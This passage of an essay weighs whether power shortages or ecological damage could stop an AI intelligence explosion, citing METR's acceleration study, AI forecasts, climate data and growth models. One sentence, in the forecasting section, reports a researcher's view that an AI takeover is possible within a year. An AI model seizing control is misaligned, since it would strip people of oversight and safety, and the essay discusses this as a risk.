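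The second figure depends on much better chips. If each operation erased a thousand bits at the Landauer limit, 10⁴⁰ operations a year would give off heat equal to about 0.75 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. On H100s, the same operations would take about 1,800 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun. But an intelligence explosion could happen with far less computation. H100s using power equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight could run about 500 billion of Erdil and Besiroglu's virtual workers, more than 60 times the world's population. Even if their estimate of the brain's computation is a thousand times too low, the same power could run half a billion workers, all of whom could do research.

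So physics comes nowhere near forbidding an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu take ordinary shortages more seriously, and estimate a 10 to 33 per cent chance that inputs such as land, energy and equipment will expand too slowly for explosive growth.

### Electricity, grids and data centres

If AI draws about 30 gigawatts, it uses a little under 1 per cent of the world's electricity. Supplying it is difficult because developers want so much power in a few places and so soon. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. New transmission lines and large power stations often take longer, so a finished data centre can be left waiting for a connection, and some developers have installed their own gas generators.

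The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose computing equipment draws nearly a gigawatt. If the power draw of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 10 gigawatts by mid-2029, about twice what New York City uses. A company building a site that size would have to plan its power supply years ahead, and a delay of a year or two would matter a great deal if it were racing competitors.

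So far, though, the figures show little sign that a general power shortage is holding AI back. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capacity has grown faster than power, so computation per watt at these sites must have doubled roughly every two years. That is somewhat slower than Koomey's law, but a site with a fixed electricity supply can still do more computation each time it replaces its chips.

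Epoch AI finds that the amount of new computing capacity added across the industry each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It attributes the faster growth in 2023 to a surge of investment in H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the slowdown is not clear evidence of an energy limit. Money could also be a constraint. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

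If power becomes scarce, its price will rise, which will push AI companies towards more efficient chips and software. A shortage would slow an intelligence explosion most if the explosion depended on building ever more data centres.

### Whether better algorithms can do without more power

AI systems also improve because researchers find better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a task needs between a fifth and a sixteenth as much computation after three years, not counting any improvement in chips. If AI systems could find such improvements themselves, Good's feedback loop could run for some time on existing data centres.

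The closest look at whether this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, the main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

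METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports two METR findings that bear on energy. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

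These results are the best evidence so far that part of Good's loop exists, but they are far from settling how strong it is. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, which much real research lacks. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

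Ruling out training compute does not rule out the computing power used for experiments. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, often by training many smaller models, which also takes chips and electricity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. When he allows for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 per cent.

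He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If a power shortage holds C fixed while AI multiplies L by ten, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. A tenfold speed-up would require about 66 times as much labour, or ten times as much of both labour and computing power.

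In this formula a shortage of power slows progress but never stops it, because enough extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. This probably overstates what labour can do. Tadepalli himself says that researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and if that is strictly true, extra labour stops helping once every available chip is busy. Progress would then depend on how much researchers learn from each experiment and how fast the power supply grows. Much of the disagreement over how far energy can slow an intelligence explosion is about which description is more accurate, and one year of partly redacted data from one company isn't enough to settle it.

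## Whether ecological damage comes first and whether AI could help

A power shortage could delay an intelligence explosion by some years. Peacock's last three steps raise a different danger, which is that the living systems industry relies on could fail before any machine is intelligent enough to help.

### What computers need from the biosphere

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers repeatedly in extremely pure water, and a large factory can use tens of thousands of tonnes a day. In 2021 Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had its worst drought in more than fifty years. The government cut off irrigation to tens of thousands of hectares of farmland, the chipmaker TSMC brought in water by lorry, and the factories kept running. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the town in North Carolina that supplies most of the very pure quartz needed to make silicon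 for chips. Production there restarted within weeks.

Peacock's third step is true, since chipmaking depends on rain, rivers and a tolerable climate. But chipmakers earn so much from each tonne of water that they can outbid almost anyone else for it. A small, rich industry can protect its supplies for a long time while farms and forests run short of water.

A chip factory needs spare parts, trained staff and safe shipping, so it would stop if trade or government collapsed, whatever the weather. Ecological damage would therefore most likely halt technical progress indirectly, through famine, bankrupt states or war. War could also halt it without ecological damage. A contributor to Do the Math's *Two Murphys, Part 2* (2026), an exchange about whether modern society will collapse or muddle through, fears a war between great powers that would not be largely about ecology.

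In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) points out that computers need elements that are becoming scarce, and that recovering these elements once they have scattered through the environment takes enormous amounts of energy. Pueyo, an ecologist, thinks this could limit the number of intelligent machines without stopping them from improving, just as an ecosystem's total growth levels off when it reaches its limits, but species that process more information often replace the earlier ones.

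### The damage so far

The World Meteorological Organization reported in January 2026 that 2025 was about 1.44 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. Natural cycles make single years warmer or cooler, so Forster, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, estimate human-caused warming separately, at 1.36 °C in 2024 and rising by 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate it would reach 2 °C in about 2048.

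Some of the harm may already be very hard to avoid. Lenton and colleagues, in the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, estimate that warm-water coral reefs pass their tipping point at about 1.2 °C of warming, which the world has already exceeded. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, conclude that if warming stays at its present level, the sea will probably rise by several metres over the coming centuries. That risk includes ice loss from West Antarctica, the case Peacock chose for his paper on climate scientists' reticence. People may make the melting unavoidable within decades, and their descendants would face the rising sea.

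The evidence on living things is more mixed. Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), in *The global human impact on biodiversity*, combined about 2,100 studies comparing sites under human pressure with similar, less disturbed ones. The sites under pressure had almost a fifth fewer species on average. Yet Saban and Wiens (2025), in *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, studied 912 recorded extinctions from the past 500 years and found that the rate peaked about a century ago in many groups. Many of the lost species lived on islands and died out because of animals people had brought there. The two findings are compatible because a species can vanish from most of its range and still survive somewhere. Saban and Wiens also warn that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones, which will have different causes.

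None of this damage is close to stopping a chip factory. The best-documented losses, such as those of reefs and local wildlife, are serious but would not stop technical progress.

### Comparing the two dates

Whether ecological damage comes before AI can contribute decisively depends on what counts as damage. Some harm that no later invention can easily undo, such as the extinction of species, has already happened. But if damage means harm bad enough to cripple advanced technology, the evidence since 2017 has weakened Peacock's case.

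Pueyo cites a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013, whose median estimates gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. On those figures, the world at the time probably faced two more decades of warming before human-level AI arrived.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects much faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

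Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Once it arrives, a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. The large jump in their forecasts came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Before that, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

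The forecast relies heavily on METR's tentative figures, which imply that AI is responsible for a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If AI's share is under half, as Tadepalli estimates, the speed-up is below 1.45. That would still be a large effect, but weaker evidence for 2027.

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and the last obstacles to automating research may be harder than the earlier ones.

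Ecological damage would cripple technology before AI can help only if at least one of several unlikely or uncertain things were true. The forecasts could be wrong by decades. At the current rate, the world will warm by about another 0.1 °C by 2030, so gradual warming is very unlikely to bring down the chip industry before then. A sudden shock might, for instance if harvests failed in several regions at once and the shortages led to war. Governments could also halt AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

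Even pessimists about civilisation often have longer periods in mind. On his blog Do the Math (2024), the physicist Tom Murphy predicts that modernity will end itself, "likely starting this century". The century has more than seventy years left, and AI could arrive early in them. The most plausible way for ecological damage to come first is that AI arrives soon but its help takes decades to have any effect.

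### Ingenuity and carrying it out

Peacock's alternative to waiting for AI is to cultivate human ingenuity. The *Presentations* page of his website lists a talk on ingenuity and "its care and feeding". His reasoning is clearest in *Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018), where he asks why nobody has found any advanced extraterrestrial civilisations and suggests that few survive long enough.

Peacock borrows a pattern that the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka found in scientific publishing. The fraction of authors with n papers is about 0.6/n², so 60 per cent have one paper, 15 per cent have two and 0.6 per cent have ten. He proposes that the number of species that survive n threats to their existence falls in a similar way as n increases. Some threats come from outside, such as asteroids, but a technological species also creates its own. He calls fossil fuels a "progress trap", Ronald Wright's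 term for an innovation that solves one problem and causes another.

If each threat killed the same share of species, the number of survivors would fall exponentially. If it falls as 1/n² instead, where n is the number of threats survived, a species that has survived one threat has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the next, while one that has survived ten has an 83 per cent chance. The odds improve either because survivors learn or because the ones that remain were sturdier from the start. Peacock compares survivors to good golfers, who make some of their own luck. The pattern suits his conclusion that "intelligent foresight and creativity" must eventually matter more than chance, and that humanity's best bet is to promote the social and economic conditions that foster them. There is no record of other civilisations to test this against, and Peacock presents the pattern only as a working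 hypothesis.

The creativity in this argument need not be human, and by late 2026 much of it comes from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who once placed the singularity far in the future, describes a run of AI results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

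On 24 November OpenAI released another AI result, an efficient algorithm for linear programming, which is the problem of finding the best plan under many simple constraints. The researcher Sophie Huiberts describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the data have. Grid operators use linear programming to decide which power stations should run, but existing software already solves most such problems quickly, so a great theoretical advance may save very little fuel.

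AI has also had practical successes, but they have come more slowly. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The software already existed when the trial began recruiting in 2021, and *The Lancet* published these results in January 2026. Most of those years were spent screening women and waiting to see who developed cancer.

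Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a general argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A proof checker can confirm a proof in hours, but there is no equivalent way to confirm that a fishing treaty or a new farming policy will work over the next thirty years.

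The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon had already defined ingenuity, in *Ingenuity Theory*, as the capacity to "generate and implement" sets of instructions that solve problems. AI has become very good at generating such instructions but has a much shorter record of implementing them.

AI might also speed up the second half, deployment. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the world's robot population most recently took six years to double, but it might double in about one year with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology. This estimate is tentative and ignores resource shortages. If it is even roughly right, deployment could take years rather than the decades that the history of industry suggests.

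Removing carbon dioxide from the air would remain difficult even with AI's help. Each trillion tonnes of the gas warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so cooling it by 0.1 °C means removing about 220 billion tonnes. Carbon dioxide is so dilute in air that separating it takes a thermodynamic minimum of about 0.44 gigajoules a tonne. At that minimum, removing 220 billion tonnes would take as much energy as the world now uses in about two months. With machines that needed 7 gigajoules a tonne, a plausible figure for current technology, it would take about two and a half years' worth. Better designs could close much of that gap, but someone would still have to build the machines, power them and store the gas.

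Peacock's answer to critics of carbon removal also applies to AI. The University of Birmingham's *Why cutting emissions still matters more than ever* makes the usual criticism, that shifting attention to such technologies is a "dangerous distraction" from cutting emissions. Peacock shares this worry, but he replies that the need to draw down carbon is a reason to counter the incentives for delay, and he sketches a policy to do so. By the same reasoning, a government could use AI where it already helps and still cut emissions as if no greater help were coming.

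### More intelligence in the same economy

Help that arrived in time could still make things worse. Pueyo imagines a superintelligence whose goals fit the market perfectly, in an economy where firms compete with almost no political restraint. Those goals come from the competition itself, not from anyone's choice. The firms that grow fastest are those that retain the most earnings, which he writes as

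RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, which depends on natural resources and the state of the environment as well as on labour L and capital K. Firms pay wages w, returns to investors i and taxes g, and δ is the wear on their capital. Competition favours any firm that raises F or cuts one of these costs, including the returns to investors, so even the owners of capital would probably lose. Under this equation, a firm gains from leaving a forest standing only if its output depends on the forest.

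At first, superintelligence would loosen the limits on growth. Firms would get more from each unit of material, and with enough energy they could recover scarce minerals from the sea or make substitutes for overused species. But Pueyo warns that faster growth could soon cancel these gains. If AI made the economy ten times as efficient in its use of resources, total resource use would return to its old level after 78 years at 3 per cent annual growth. At 30 per cent, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, it would take less than nine years. After that, the damage would grow with the economy, and Pueyo expects "generalized ecological disruption".

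This is a thought experiment with extreme assumptions, and governments that taxed pollution or protected land would change the outcome. Pueyo doubts that they could resist global competition and firms that shape what people want. His argument matters for Peacock because competition between firms would be enough to produce this outcome, even if AI arrived in time and was not hostile.

Richard Heinberg, an American writer on energy who died in July 2026, doubted that people lacked intelligence. Heinberg (2025), in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, argues that most environmental problems concern limits, and that solving them means restraining what people want. He says everyone already knows that the way to stop global warming is to extract less fossil fuel, but people look for clever alternatives because they don't want to do it. An AI would therefore add more intelligence when humanity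 already has plenty, and if people use it to pursue the same goals, it will also help them drill and consume faster. Heinberg thinks a wise machine would be different, but that only wise people could create one.

Heinberg also repeats warnings that AI is an oversold and unprofitable scam. The claim that it is oversold is now out of date, but his main argument doesn't depend on it and becomes more worrying if AI works well. The argument's weakness is that it treats people's willingness to restrain themselves as separate from technology. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s, which made burning less coal much less of a sacrifice, although no invention makes a country leave its remaining coal in the ground.

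In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) expects emissions from the electricity that data centres use to rise from about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million in 2035, or up to 500 million if AI grows very fast. It estimates that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, they could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 per cent, or more than a billion tonnes. These savings would be well over twice the data centres' emissions even in the high case.

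The estimate leaves out inventions that AI has yet to make and dates from before the acceleration that METR measured. Still, AI's emissions are small enough to leave some margin in the comparison. At 30 gigawatts and the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, AI now causes roughly 120 million tonnes of emissions a year, about a third of 1 per cent of the energy-related total. The savings are much less certain. The agency sees no momentum that would ensure such wide adoption, and warns that rebound effects could cancel part of the gain, for example if self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains.
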